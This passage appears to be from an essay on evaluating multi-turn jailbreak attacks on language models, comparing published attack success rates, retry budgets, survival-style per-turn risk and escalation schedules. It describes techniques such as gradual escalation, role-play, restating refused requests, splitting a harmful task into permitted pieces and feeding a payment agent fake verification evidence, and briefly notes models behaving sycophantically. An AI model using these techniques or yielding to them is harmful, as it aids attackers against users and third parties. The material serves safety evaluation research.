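| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | 88% | Less than 1 |

GPT-5.4's rate rises ninefold, from 2.74% to 24.68%. Five independent tries at 2.74% would already give 1 − 0.9726⁵, or 13%, and about ten would give the observed rate. For Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, five or six tries would be enough. When the single-turn rate is low, five tries multiply it by nearly five, so extra attempts alone would produce roughly a fivefold increase.

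It is unclear how many tries Cisco's testers had, because Conley and Chang don't state how many turns an attack took. They calculate the multi-turn rate over 6,986 "attacks", about 4.8 per conversation. If each attack was a run of several turns, five is a plausible number of tries. If an attack was closer to a single exchange, the multi-turn rate is already a rate per try, and extra tries would explain very little of the increase.

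A bigger problem is that the single-turn and multi-turn tests used different prompts, and Cisco's team had deliberately included prompts that were likely to work. The choice of prompts may therefore explain some of the gap between the two rates, in either direction. If both tests had made the same requests in the same way, extra chances could not have lowered the rate, but the rate for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell from 34.05% in the single-turn test to 7.89% in the multi-turn test. The rates for the other two Nova models fell by more than 34 percentage points each.

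The Grok results are better evidence that something changes within a conversation, because both versions faced the same tests. With reasoning turned on, the single-turn attack success rate fell by about 10 points and the multi-turn rate by about 45. The number of single-turn tries needed to match the multi-turn rate fell from five to two, although the testers presumably had similar turn budgets. Reasoning may help Grok recognise where a conversation is going, or it may make Grok more consistent, so that it will probably refuse a request again after refusing it once.

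In Cisco's results, gradual escalation had the lowest success rate of the five multi-turn strategies that Conley and Chang compared, at 20.04%, while role-play had the highest, at 29.89%. If multi-turn attacks worked mainly by weakening the model's refusals over successive turns, escalation should have done better.

Cisco also has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a security product, AI Defense, and names it in the study's announcement while arguing that protection has to move outside the model. This is a reason to be careful with the report's subtitle, *How Frontier Closed Models Collapse Under Iterative Pressure*, though it doesn't make the measured rates wrong.

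### Why the formula is only a rough check

The formula treats every request as equally likely to succeed, but a single-turn rate is an average over requests, some much easier than others. Suppose 5% of requests work half the time and the other 95% work 0.25% of the time. The average is 2.74%, the same as GPT-5.4's, but five tries at each request would succeed on only about 6% of them, because most of the extra tries go to requests that almost never work. If 2.74% of requests always worked and the rest never did, retrying would not raise the success rate.

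This can be checked against real retries. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran *MultiBreak*, their large set of scripted multi-turn attacks, and four older sets repeatedly on several models. The table gives their results for GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, with the model Llama Guard as the judge. Each try is one complete scripted conversation.

| Test set | One try | Five tries, measured | Five tries, by the formula |
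|---|---|---|---|
| CoSafe | 1.9% | 3.6% | 9% |
| RedQueen | 6.2% | 16.0% | 27% |
| SafeDialBench | 7.8% | 15.1% | 33% |
| MHJ | 40.2% | 50.0% | 92% |
| MultiBreak | 74.8% | 85.7% | 99.9% |

The formula overestimates the rate every time. On CoSafe, where the starting rate is closest to GPT-5.4's in Cisco's test, five tries less than doubled the rate. If GPT-5.4 behaved similarly, sending each prompt five times would produce a rate well below 13%, and luck alone would be a poor explanation for 24.68%.

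The formula doesn't account for a tester who adapts. These scripts never change, but an adaptive tester can drop an approach that failed and try another. The second try may then have a better chance than the first, so the formula could predict too low a rate. Since the two errors point in opposite directions, a multi-turn rate near or above the formula's prediction doesn't show whether history had an effect.

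### The same goals with one message and with several

Song and colleagues also compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same harmful goals, which Cisco's study did not do, and gave each attack one try. The multi-turn attacks did better, and their lead grew as the conversations went from two turns to six. For goals with six-turn conversations, the largest gains, of up to 44.8%, came in the categories of harm where single messages had done worst.

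This is some of the more direct evidence that context matters. Song and colleagues wrote all the messages in advance, so the tester couldn't learn from refusals during the test. We would also expect the lead to grow if a longer history weakened refusals.

Song and colleagues selected only the multi-turn attacks for success, though. They generated conversations, tried them on several models and kept those that worked often enough. They used a separate program to write the single-turn messages. Proven attacks will usually succeed more often than newly written ones, whatever the number of turns. To remove this advantage, they could have put the single-turn messages through the same selection, or tested unselected conversations.

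The 44.8% also comes from the categories with the lowest single-turn rates. Some of those rates were probably low by chance or because the program wrote weak messages on those subjects, so almost any second method would have looked better there. I trust the overall trend more than the largest gain.

### When the user just asks again

Sheoran and Hao (2026), in *MultiTurnPSB*, tested medical chatbots with 466 questions that call for a careful answer or a refusal. GPT-4o-mini then played a user who kept pressing for three more turns. They report the share of unsafe replies at each turn separately, which partly addresses the problem that longer conversations give a chatbot more chances to fail. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to draw an unsafe reply, the rate at turn 4 would be the same as at turn 1.

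| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

*Share of replies that the judge rated unsafe.*

For GPT-4.1-mini, nearly all of the increase came at turn 2. In 238 of the 466 conversations, the simulated user just restated the request at that turn. Even if all the other turn 2 messages drew unsafe replies, at least 134 unsafe replies must have followed a restatement, which is repetition rather than gradual escalation.

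It is less clear how many refusals the restatements overturned. GPT-4.1-mini had already given an unsafe reply to about 162 of the original questions, and the simulated user may have restated the request mostly in those conversations. GPT-4o-mini also served as the judge and saw only the latest message and reply, so a more explicit message could have affected its rating. A simple control would be to send each restatement in a new conversation. If the restatements drew unsafe replies equally often there, the conversation history would not be the cause of those replies.

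Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at almost the same rate and became safer with every turn. It explicitly pointed out the manipulation in 0.9% of its replies at turn 1 and 38.8% at turn 4. Conversation history can therefore strengthen refusals as well as weaken them.

The usual attack success rate would hide this improvement. It counts a conversation as a failure if any reply is unsafe, so Claude's rate starts at 31.8% and cannot fall as turns are added. A tester who looked only at that rate might report that longer conversations made Claude less safe, when its replies were getting safer.

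### One family of attacks can carry the result

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) used 4,371 attacks from a public contest with prize money, in which people tried to get an AI payment agent to send money to recipients outside its policy. Uchibeke replayed the attacks on 14 models in a simulated bank, once with only the attacker's final message and once with the full sequence of messages. The test needed no judge because the bank's records showed whether the money had moved.

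On the levels where the policy allowed some recipients and forbade others, the full sequence of messages worked nearly 14 times as often as the final message alone. Almost all of that difference came from one family of attacks.

| Attacks | Final message only | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|
| The one family | 1 of 2,184 | 112 of 2,183 |
| All others | 9 of 37,140 | 18 of 35,335 |

*Replays in which a model with no outside check paid a forbidden recipient.*

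Most of the successes in that family came from just eight contest sessions, in which the attackers supplied fake evidence that the recipient had already been checked. This worked on seven of the 14 models at least once. The conversation history contributed by misleading the models about the facts, rather than by gradually wearing down their refusals. Training a model to keep refusing under pressure might not help much with that, but checking the recipient independently would. Uchibeke's company develops such a check, which blocked every forbidden payment in the test.

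For all the other attacks, the rate only about doubled, from 9 successes to 18, and these numbers are too small to estimate the size of the effect well. The comparison favours the full sequence because a final message can be meaningless without the ones before it, and because the full sequence gives the model more opportunities to make a payment. But it also works against the full sequence, which is probably weaker than a live attacker would be, as with the recorded attacks in NRT-Bench.

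The payment test covers one kind of task, so it can't show that multi-turn effects are narrow in general. It does show how one successful trick can produce a large average difference. Evaluators who report a gap between single-turn and multi-turn rates should therefore break it down by attack type and by the person or program that wrote the attacks.

### Whether the turns themselves are necessary

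Several experiments suggest that an attack can often succeed with fewer turns, or with only one. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained a model to attack AI agents and found similar peak success rates with a single turn (73.1%) and with up to three (77.4%). In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested models that are now old and found that conversations condensed into one message did comparably well, better on some models and worse on others. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) reran successful conversations without their earliest messages and found that about half of the messages were enough on average.

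Context may still matter despite these results. A condensed message keeps much of what the user said in the original conversation, so it may succeed because the content matters more than the back-and-forth. The messages that Wei and colleagues removed may also have helped the tester discover the ones that worked. An attacker who doesn't yet know the shorter version might still need the whole conversation.

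Whether a conversation adds risk may also depend on the task. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) compared testers that adapted over several turns with testers that adapted a single message. The better approach varied with the task and the model, but later turns always revealed some new failures. Multi-turn tests can therefore be worth running even when they don't raise the overall success rate.

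### A comparison that would separate the explanations

Evaluators could separate the effect of conversation history from the effect of extra attempts by comparing three conditions with the same tester, harmful goals, number of model calls and judge.

| Condition | Can the tester learn from earlier replies? | Does the model see the history? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat one message in new conversations | No | No |
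| Write a new message for each new conversation | Yes | No |
| Continue one conversation | Yes | Yes |

The gap between the first two conditions measures how much the tester gains by adapting, and the gap between the last two measures how much the conversation history adds. Suppose the success rates were 8%, 20% and 24% with ten calls per goal. Adaptation would then account for 12 percentage points and the history for 4. Comparing one message with one conversation might have made the history look far more important.

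*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) comes close to this design. It gives its single-turn methods roughly as many calls as its multi-turn ones. In one single-turn method, the attacking model can refine its message up to five times, while the tested model never sees the earlier tries. However, the paper compares whole attack methods, which differ in how they write their messages as well as in whether they build up a history, so a difference in success could not be attributed to the history alone.

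A comparison between one long conversation and repeated new ones should count every call towards the limit, including harmless opening messages, because a tester who uses four calls to build up to a request could have used them for four direct attempts. The tester should also be free to write messages that suit each condition. A message that refers to an earlier reply makes no sense in a new conversation, so resending it there would overstate the effect of the conversation history.

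In all three conditions, the judge should see only the harmful goal and the latest reply. If it also saw the earlier messages, it might rate the same reply more harshly after a suspicious conversation. If the harm comes from combining several replies, the judge needs to see all of them, including those from separate conversations.

Evaluators should run the comparison separately for each model and record the result of every call. Averaging the results for GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could hide the effect of conversation history, which seems to make one model less safe and the other safer.

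If the continuing conversation still does better, evaluators could also run the non-escalating conversation mentioned earlier as a control for length, keeping it on the same subject until the final request. If that worked as well as escalating, the gradual steps would have added nothing.

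## How many turns a test should run

Total calls to the tested model are a better measure of effort than the number of turns for comparing one long conversation fairly with many short ones. The call total includes every reply the model writes, even those the tester throws away, so it covers the retries and restarts that a turn count leaves out.

Suppose a test allows ten turns, three retries at each turn and four restarts from the beginning. The tester can then call the model 200 times for a single harmful goal (10 turns × 4 attempts × 5 runs) and still describe a success as a ten-turn conversation.

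Retries are the easiest calls to lose track of. In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) generated 7,525 automated escalation attacks on four open-weight models, with up to eight turns each. The program could delete a refused exchange and try again up to twice per attack, and the recorded turns omit the deleted exchanges. An attack recorded as eight turns may therefore have taken ten calls.

Even a count of total calls leaves out the work done before the conversation. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Someone who has a jailbreak from such a search may need only one turn to use it, so a turn count would greatly understate the effort behind the attack.

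### The limits recent studies chose

Three more studies illustrate how testers set these limits. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, tested nine small and mid-sized models on 989 requests about financial misconduct. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, ran 15 conversations against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful goals.

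| Study | Limit on one attempt | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dimino and colleagues | 5 turns | None stated |
| Ozmen and Majumdar | 8 turns and 2 retries | None stated |
| Owiredu-Ashley | 10 turns | The attacking model lost sight of its goal in longer conversations |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 50 calls, then at most 10 | Each method's original settings, then equal limits for all |
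| Franco | 3 steps of a branching search, or 12 rounds of rewording in 8 parallel streams | None stated |

None of these limits comes from evidence about how long real attackers keep going. Owiredu-Ashley dropped an original plan of 30 turns because the attacking model began to copy the target model's friendly tone after about 15. By turns 20 to 30 it was thanking the target for its insights, so a 30-turn test with that attacker would have contained perhaps 15 turns of attack.

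Sometimes cost alone limits a test. Franco dropped one of the attack campaigns against Fable 5.1 after the credits ran out, and Owiredu-Ashley had planned 6,000 conversations but could not afford them. An attacker with more money or patience could continue past the point where the testers stopped.

### How much the budget changes the result

In MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the budget by running five published multi-turn methods on 159 harmful goals from HarmBench under two budgets. Under the first, each method kept its original paper's settings, with up to 50 calls per goal. Under the second, every method had at most 10 calls and three retries per turn, with no restarts. The table gives the attack success rates for two of the four models tested, both now old.

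| Method | GPT-5, original budget | GPT-5, at most 10 calls | Llama-3-70B, original budget | Llama-3-70B, at most 10 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 89.9% | 69.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 97.5% | 84.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 59.8% | 23.9% |

With the smaller budget, Chain of Attack's success rate fell by 35 percentage points on GPT-5, and ActorBreaker's fell by 36 on Llama-3-70B. The success rate of Crescendo, the escalation attack that Russinovich and colleagues introduced, barely changed on either model, and on GPT-4o it rose from 74.2% to 79.3%. A smaller budget shouldn't help an attacker, so differences of about five points in this experiment are probably noise.

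Success rates fell most for methods that abandon a failing conversation and try another approach. ActorBreaker and X-Teaming restart with a new strategy, and Chain of Attack can backtrack repeatedly. Their original success rates therefore partly measured how much searching the tester allowed.

The main limitation for choosing a turn budget is that Zhang and colleagues cut retries, restarts and total calls together. The pattern suggests starting over and backing up mattered more than the length of any one conversation. If that is right, a tester who raised the cap from 10 turns to 30 but still forbade restarts would miss much of the benefit of the larger budget. Each method also kept its own judge, and some judges were far more lenient than others, so the table is better for comparing budgets than for ranking methods.

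Restarts can change the ranking of attack methods too. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran complete attacks up to 15 times for each goal, stopping once an attack succeeded. They compared Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's and kept everything else the same. Crescendo had most of its successes within the first few runs, while X-Teaming gained more slowly and ended at about the same level. If testing had stopped after two or three runs, Crescendo would have looked clearly better. Some goals were still not achieved after 15 runs, so restarts also reach a point where they add little.

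### Why early successes don't settle the matter

Most of the successes in these studies came early, which seems to favor short tests. Ozmen and Majumdar's attacks succeeded 69.6% of the time, and the successful ones took 3.3 turns on average. In ADVERSA, the attacker succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, three times at the first message and once at the second. Franco reports that the first step of the branching search produced 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1, and concludes that further iterations gain the attacker little.

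The three attacks in ADVERSA that succeeded on the first message exposed single-turn failures. No earlier turns had influenced the model, and a single-turn test with the same messages would have found these failures. The conversations ended before any escalation could begin, so they provide no evidence of how those models handle it. Owiredu-Ashley had trained the attacking model on single-turn examples, which probably made it better at opening messages than at following them up.

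Franco's "steps" are a different thing from turns. At each step, the search rewrites the prompt in the light of the model's last replies, which makes a step closer to a round of retries than to the next message in an escalating conversation. The search also stopped after three steps, with about 94% of the goals against Fable 5 still unbroken. Knowing that the few successes came early doesn't tell us much about what a longer search would do to the rest. (The counts are approximate, because the totals in this part of the study don't match its confirmed successes, which were 393 for Fable 5 and 685 for Fable 5.1.)

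The average of 3.3 turns is weak evidence that later turns are safer, because it covers only successful attacks, and none of those could take more than eight turns. If every turn had carried the same risk of about 14%, as many attacks would have succeeded within eight turns as actually did, and the successes would have taken 3.7 turns on average.

### The risk at each turn

A more useful number is the chance that a conversation fails at a given turn, if it hasn't failed before. Medical researchers use survival analysis when a study ends while some patients are still alive, because they know only that those patients survived at least until the end of the study. The same methods work for conversations, because when a conversation reaches the cap without a failure, testers know only that it didn't fail up to that turn.

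Let *n*ₜ be the number of conversations that are still running at the start of turn *t*, and let *d*ₜ be the number that fail at that turn. The risk at turn *t* is:

hₜ = dₜ / nₜ

The share of conversations that get through the first *t* turns without a failure is:

S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ)

Suppose a tester runs 100 conversations with a cap of three turns, and 20 fail at turn 1, 8 at turn 2 and 4 at turn 3.

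| Turn | Still running | Fail at this turn | Risk at this turn | Failed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 80 | 8 | 10% | 28% |
| 3 | 72 | 4 | 5.6% | 32% |

When the test stopped, 68 conversations were still running, and whether they would have failed depends on the risk at later turns, which nobody tested. Because the risk seems to be falling quickly, the tester might still report that 32% of conversations fail and that nearly all the danger is in the first two turns, but the test supports those claims only for the turns it covered.

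| Risk per turn after turn 3 | Failed by turn 10 | Failed by turn 20 | Failed by turn 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Keeps halving | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 1% | 37% | 43% | 58% |
| 5% | 53% | 72% | 94% |

All four rows fit the results of the three-turn test equally well, so the failure rate at turn 20 could be 32% or 72%. Running more three-turn conversations would not show which is right, because they don't test later turns.

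It would help a lot to continue the 68 conversations that had not yet failed. Running each for three more turns would take at most 204 calls, fewer than the 252 the test had already used. If the risk of failure were 5% per turn, we would expect about ten more failures. If it were 1%, we would expect only two and have about a 13% chance of seeing none, so the tester would need to continue the conversations for longer to rule out a risk that small.

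### What the published results look like this way

The same analysis applies to Ozmen and Majumdar's data. Of their 7,525 attacks, 2,926 reached turn 6 because the rest had already succeeded, and 21.9% of those 2,926 succeeded by turn 8. The average risk per turn was therefore about 17% over the first five turns and about 8% over the last three. The risk roughly halved but was still well above zero when the test stopped. If it had stayed at 8%, the overall success rate would have risen from 70% at turn 8 to 84% at turn 16.

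The fall from 17% to 8% may not mean that any conversation became safer as it went on. The four models' success rates ranged from 48% to 81%, and conversations with the easier models drop out of the data first. If half of all conversations had a constant risk of 40% per turn and the other half 5%, the average risk would be 22.5% at turn 1 and about 8% at turn 6, because most of the high-risk conversations would already have failed. Evaluators should therefore calculate the risk separately for each model, and for each kind of harm if they have enough conversations.

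Dimino and colleagues report how many requests had succeeded after each turn, which lets readers calculate each model's risk at each turn. The totals are misleading for two of the models.

| Turn | Qwen3-30B-A3B, failed so far | Qwen3-30B-A3B, risk at this turn | Nemotron-3-Nano, failed so far | Nemotron-3-Nano, risk at this turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 59% | 53.3% | 53% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 14% | 76.3% | 49% |
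| 3 | 72.2% | 21% | 89.0% | 54% |
| 4 | 76.6% | 16% | 93.8% | 44% |
| 5 | 80.1% | 15% | 95.9% | 34% |

Nemotron's total rises by 23 percentage points at turn 2 but by only 2 at turn 5, when few requests were left to fail. About a third of the requests that had not failed by turn 4 still failed at turn 5. For Qwen, the risk drops sharply after the first turn and then stays between 14% and 21% with no clear decline, so the total would probably have kept rising in a longer test.

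Which model looks safer also depends on the turn cap. Nemotron does better than Qwen in a one-turn test but worse in every longer test, and by turn 5 the gap is nearly 16 points.

These risks are probably higher than a real attacker would find, because the attacking model received the judges' feedback after every turn, which ordinary users don't get. Nemotron's figure for turn 5 is also based on only about 60 conversations.

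ADVERSA provides the best evidence for stopping early, because none of its 11 remaining conversations failed after turn 2 and the models' refusals tended to become firmer. Those conversations included at least 85 more turns in which the attacker sent a message. But if the true risk were 2% per turn, there would still be about a one in six chance of seeing no failures in that many turns, and a 50-turn conversation would fail 64% of the time.

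The calculation also assumes that conversations which end for other reasons were no safer or more dangerous than the ones that continued. This is reasonable when every conversation stops at the same cap, but less reasonable when human testers give up on conversations that look hopeless. The remaining conversations are then the ones where an attack is more likely to succeed, so the estimated risk will be too high. In ADVERSA, a conversation would also have ended if the attacking model had refused twice in a row to write its message. Testers should record why each conversation ended and how many were still running at each turn.

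### OpenAI's budget curve

A single success rate can't show how protection changes with the attacker's budget, so it makes sense to report results for a range of budgets. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI plots the "worst-case defender success rate", where higher is better, against the attacker's budget, using adaptive multi-turn attacks from its own red teaming. The result is close to a survival curve. Readers can see how quickly protection falls as the budget grows, and can look up the budget that matches the attacker they are worried about.

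The card's text doesn't define the unit of the budget. It could be turns, retries, complete conversations or something else, and the MT-JailBench results suggest that these are not interchangeable. Without the unit, the curve can show that one model resists attacks better than another under the same test, but a hospital or bank can't use it to work out how many messages an attacker would need.

OpenAI expects more variance at high budgets, because both the model and the judge that grades it have to be right in every scenario. The chance of a judge error grows with each reply, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with each try. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless replies, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5% in ten replies and 39% in 100. A curve that falls at high budgets may therefore be partly due to judge errors. Testers can check this by having people read the successes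 that appear only at high budgets, which are usually few enough to read in full.

This test doesn't suspend accounts, which matters more at high budgets than at low ones. The simulated attacker can continue to the largest budget on the curve, but a real attacker's account on the public product might be suspended before then.

### Choosing a budget

A reasonable rule is to run a test until the attacker in the threat model would give up, and to stop earlier only if the results so far show that the remaining turns could not change the conclusion much.

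The first part is easiest to estimate in total calls. Someone with no special skill who spends an hour, at two minutes a message, can send 30 messages. An automated attacker is limited by the price of calls. On a public product, either attacker may lose the account before reaching those limits. These are rough guesses, but if the evaluator writes them down, other people can dispute them, which is harder to do with an unexplained cap of five or ten turns.

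How the attacker would divide those calls also matters. In the worked example, an attacker with 18 calls could restart after every third turn and have six short conversations. If each had an independent 32% chance of success, at least one would succeed 90% of the time, which is better than continuing a single conversation under any of the four assumptions in the table. Real restarts would probably do worse, as the repeated runs in the previous section did. The evaluator should try both approaches on a small sample, with the same number of calls for each, and use the more effective one in the main test, since a sensible attacker would do the same.

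That small sample should run well past the expected budget, perhaps to twice its length, so that the evaluator can see the risk at later turns. To decide whether a cap of *t* turns is enough when the attacker might continue to turn *N*, let *u* be the highest risk per turn that the later results can't rule out. The most that the missing turns could add to the failure rate is then:

S(t) × (1 − (1 − u)ᴺ⁻ᵗ)

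A test can stop at turn *t* if later turns could add less to the failure rate than the difference the evaluator cares about. In the worked example, *S*(3) is 0.68. If the attacker might go on to turn 20 and the evaluator will accept an error of five percentage points, the risk after turn 3 would have to be below about 0.45% per turn. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 670 further turns without a failure, or roughly ten more in each of the 68 surviving conversations, so a three-turn test cannot show that stopping at turn 3 is justified.

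A flat curve justifies stopping only if the tester was still attacking. Someone should read a sample of late messages to check that they still pursue the goal, because a curve that goes flat at turn 15 could mean either that the tested model is robust or that the attacking model has started complimenting it instead of attacking. Turns in which the attacking model refuses to write anything shouldn't count as resistance by the tested model.

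The cap also has to leave room for escalation. If the tester's plan reaches the harmful request at turn 6, a five-turn test will find almost nothing, however weak the model is. A tester who knows the cap may escalate faster to fit within it. Owiredu-Ashley, for example, told the attacking model that it had a limited number of turns. The first eight turns of a 30-turn test may therefore differ from an eight-turn test, and an evaluator who wants results for both lengths should run both tests.

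The rule needs changing for two of the threat models described earlier. For an expert with a long task, the turn budget should cover the whole task instead of ending at the first harmful reply. A distressed user has no turn budget, so the evaluator should base the test's length on real conversations of the same kind, including the longest ones.

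## How the steps of an escalation are chosen

Two testers with the same turn budget can spend it very differently. One might open with a borderline request and press it for ten turns, while another asks eight harmless questions and makes the harmful request only twice. The rule that decides how far each message moves towards the harmful request is the escalation schedule. It has four parts:

- **Starting level:** where the first message sits on the severity ladder.
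- **Step size:** how many levels the next message rises after the model helps.
- **Response to a refusal:** whether the tester repeats the request, backs off, starts again or gives up.
- **Stopping rule:** the result, refusal count or turn budget that ends the conversation.

If the starting level is *a*, the step size is *s* and the model never refuses, the tester first asks for the full harmful result (level 5) at this turn, rounded up:

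1 + (5 − a) / s

A tester who starts at level 0 and rises one level per turn reaches level 5 on turn 6. A tester who starts at level 2 reaches it on turn 4, and one who starts at level 0 but spends two turns on each level reaches it on turn 11.

Refusals make the schedules diverge further. Suppose a model refuses the first request at level 4 but would help with the next one.

| After a refusal, the tester | Levels of the user's messages |
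|---|---|
| Gives up | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Asks again at the same level | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 |
| Drops back a level first | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5 |
| Deletes the refused exchange and rewords the request | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, plus one deleted message |

The first tester reports that the model is safe, and the other three report a failure. In the last row, the model's context also leaves out its earlier refusal, so it lacks a warning sign that it would have had in the other conversations.

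The levels are ranks, so the steps between them aren't equally large. The step from level 3 to level 4 crosses the line where the model should stop helping, while the step from 0 to 1 does not. Someone also has to grade the messages, and two people may disagree about whether a request is borderline.

Testers get their messages from five main sources.

| Source of the messages | What it measures well | What it misses |
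|---|---|---|
| Fixed transcripts | Differences between models that receive the same messages | How an attacker would react to each model |
| Adaptive programs | What a persistent automated attacker can get | Approaches the program never tries |
| Human experts | What skilled people can get in a set time | What less skilled people would do |
| Simulated users | How a model treats a certain kind of person over a conversation | Whether real people behave that way |
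| Continued real conversations | Whether a model can recover from a realistic bad situation | Whether it would have got into that situation |

### When another model wrote the earlier replies

Testers can reuse a recorded conversation in two ways. They can send only the user's messages and let the new model write all the replies, but the later messages may not fit those replies. Or they can supply the whole conversation up to some point, so that the messages fit, but the new model then has to continue from replies it didn't write.

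Sending only the user's messages tends to make a model look safer than it is, as probably happened with Claude Haiku 4.5 in NRT-Bench, the simulated power plant.

Supplying the whole conversation can mislead in either direction. In actual use, a model's failure rate depends on the histories that it helps to create:

Σ P_new(H) × P_new(failure | H)

The sum runs over all possible histories *H*. A test that continues an older model's conversations measures something else:

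Σ P_old(H) × P_new(failure | H)

Suppose half of the old model's conversations have gone wrong by the time the test begins, but only 5% of the new model's would have. The new model fails 60% of the time after a bad history and 2% of the time after a good one. The test would give a failure rate of 31%, while the rate in actual use would be about 5%. If the old model's conversations went wrong less often than the new model's, the test would instead underestimate the new model's failure rate.

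Anthropic deliberately accepted this mismatch in a test it described in December 2025. It had newer Claude models continue, from the middle, real conversations in which users had expressed suicidal thoughts or other mental health struggles. The earlier replies came from older Claude models, some of which had handled the situation badly. A model treats those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so the test measures whether it can change course. Anthropic also ran conversations about suicide and self-harm with simulated users.

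| Model | Simulated users | Continued real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 56% | 36% |

*Share of cases that the model handled appropriately.*

Both tests put these three models in the same order, but the results no longer agreed when Anthropic tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. With a simulated user, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 all scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1, where lower is better. When they continued older real conversations, they corrected course only 10%, 16.5% and 37% of the time, respectively.

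Anthropic attributes Opus 4.5's low score mainly to training that made the model push back less, because users can find constant pushback excessive. The choice of conversations may also matter. Anthropic didn't select them for bad replies, so some may have contained little to correct, and a correction rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many conversations needed correcting.

Anthropic originally reported a score of 70% for Opus 4.5 on the continued self-harm conversations, rather than 91%. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the lower score came from an earlier version of Opus 4.5. Evaluators need to name the exact version they tested, because these two versions scored 21 percentage points apart.

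### People and programs that adapt

Adaptive testers avoid sending messages that don't fit the conversation, because they write each one after reading the last reply. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reported how professional red teamers at the data company Scale AI did against Llama-3-8B with four defences. The models are long outdated, but the procedure is still a useful example.

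For each of 240 harmful goals from HarmBench, one person had 30 minutes to achieve the goal. If they only partly succeeded, a second person tried without seeing the first one's work. A human reviewer checked each apparent success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a third person tried. GPT-4o then checked the approved results.

| Defence | Human testers | Six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
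| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |

*Attack success rates. The fourth defence, Cygnet, had no comparable automated result.*

The automated attacks used a single turn, while the people could hold a conversation, and sometimes a second or third person also tried. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, the automated escalation attack, because its code wasn't yet public. The gap is good evidence that the automated tests of the time missed a lot, but it doesn't show that people choose their steps better than a program that can also hold a conversation.

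The human results also depend on the testers' expertise. The testers had no technical experience in biosecurity, and 30 minutes was too short for those questions, so Li and colleagues removed the time limit. The testers then succeeded on 51.2% of 43 questions, still twice the rate of the six automated attacks combined. Specialists might have done better in less time.

Li and colleagues published 537 of the successful conversations as MHJ, the dataset used in the earlier comparison of repeated tries. The conversations average 5.4 user messages each. All of them had worked on the model they were written for, but when Song and colleagues ran them as fixed scripts against GPT-4.1-mini, only 40.2% worked on the first try. Part of the drop is probably because a fixed script can't adapt to the model's replies, but the target model and the judge were also different.

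Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives newer results for people and programs. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce known software exploits and sent over 6,500 requests. They never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. They averaged nearly 90 requests an hour, so software presumably sent many of them, and this was hardly a test of people working by hand.

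In 10 of their 11 candidate successes, the testers split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows and never told Fable 5.1 the overall objective. Those requests stay low on the severity ladder throughout. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective, so skilled testers may have found that escalating towards it was a waste of time. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, but only with help from a second, less capable model.

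An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan got useful answers from the same model to 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. Answering a question is a different task from producing a working exploit, so these results don't show whether people or programs make better testers.

Anthropic also runs its own adaptive program against the model with its safeguards on. A language model plays the red teamer and can make up to 400 calls. It finds out when a safeguard has blocked it and can rewind to an earlier point, as in the last row of the refusal table. An automated check for each task determines whether the attacker achieved its goal. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacks about as well as its predecessor. Anthropic ran the whole test eight times per model, which matters because an adaptive program rarely writes the same conversation twice.

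People can also devise strategies for a program to apply. In the jailbreak test whose results OpenAI plots against attacker budget, the strategies come from its internal red teaming exercises. A program can apply an expert's idea far more often than the expert could, but it may still miss strategies the experts didn't think of.

### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model instructed to behave like a particular person, who may want something harmful or may just be in distress. Unlike a real person in distress, a simulated one follows an escalation schedule, because someone has to decide how quickly signs of risk appear and what the person does when the model being tested suggests getting help.

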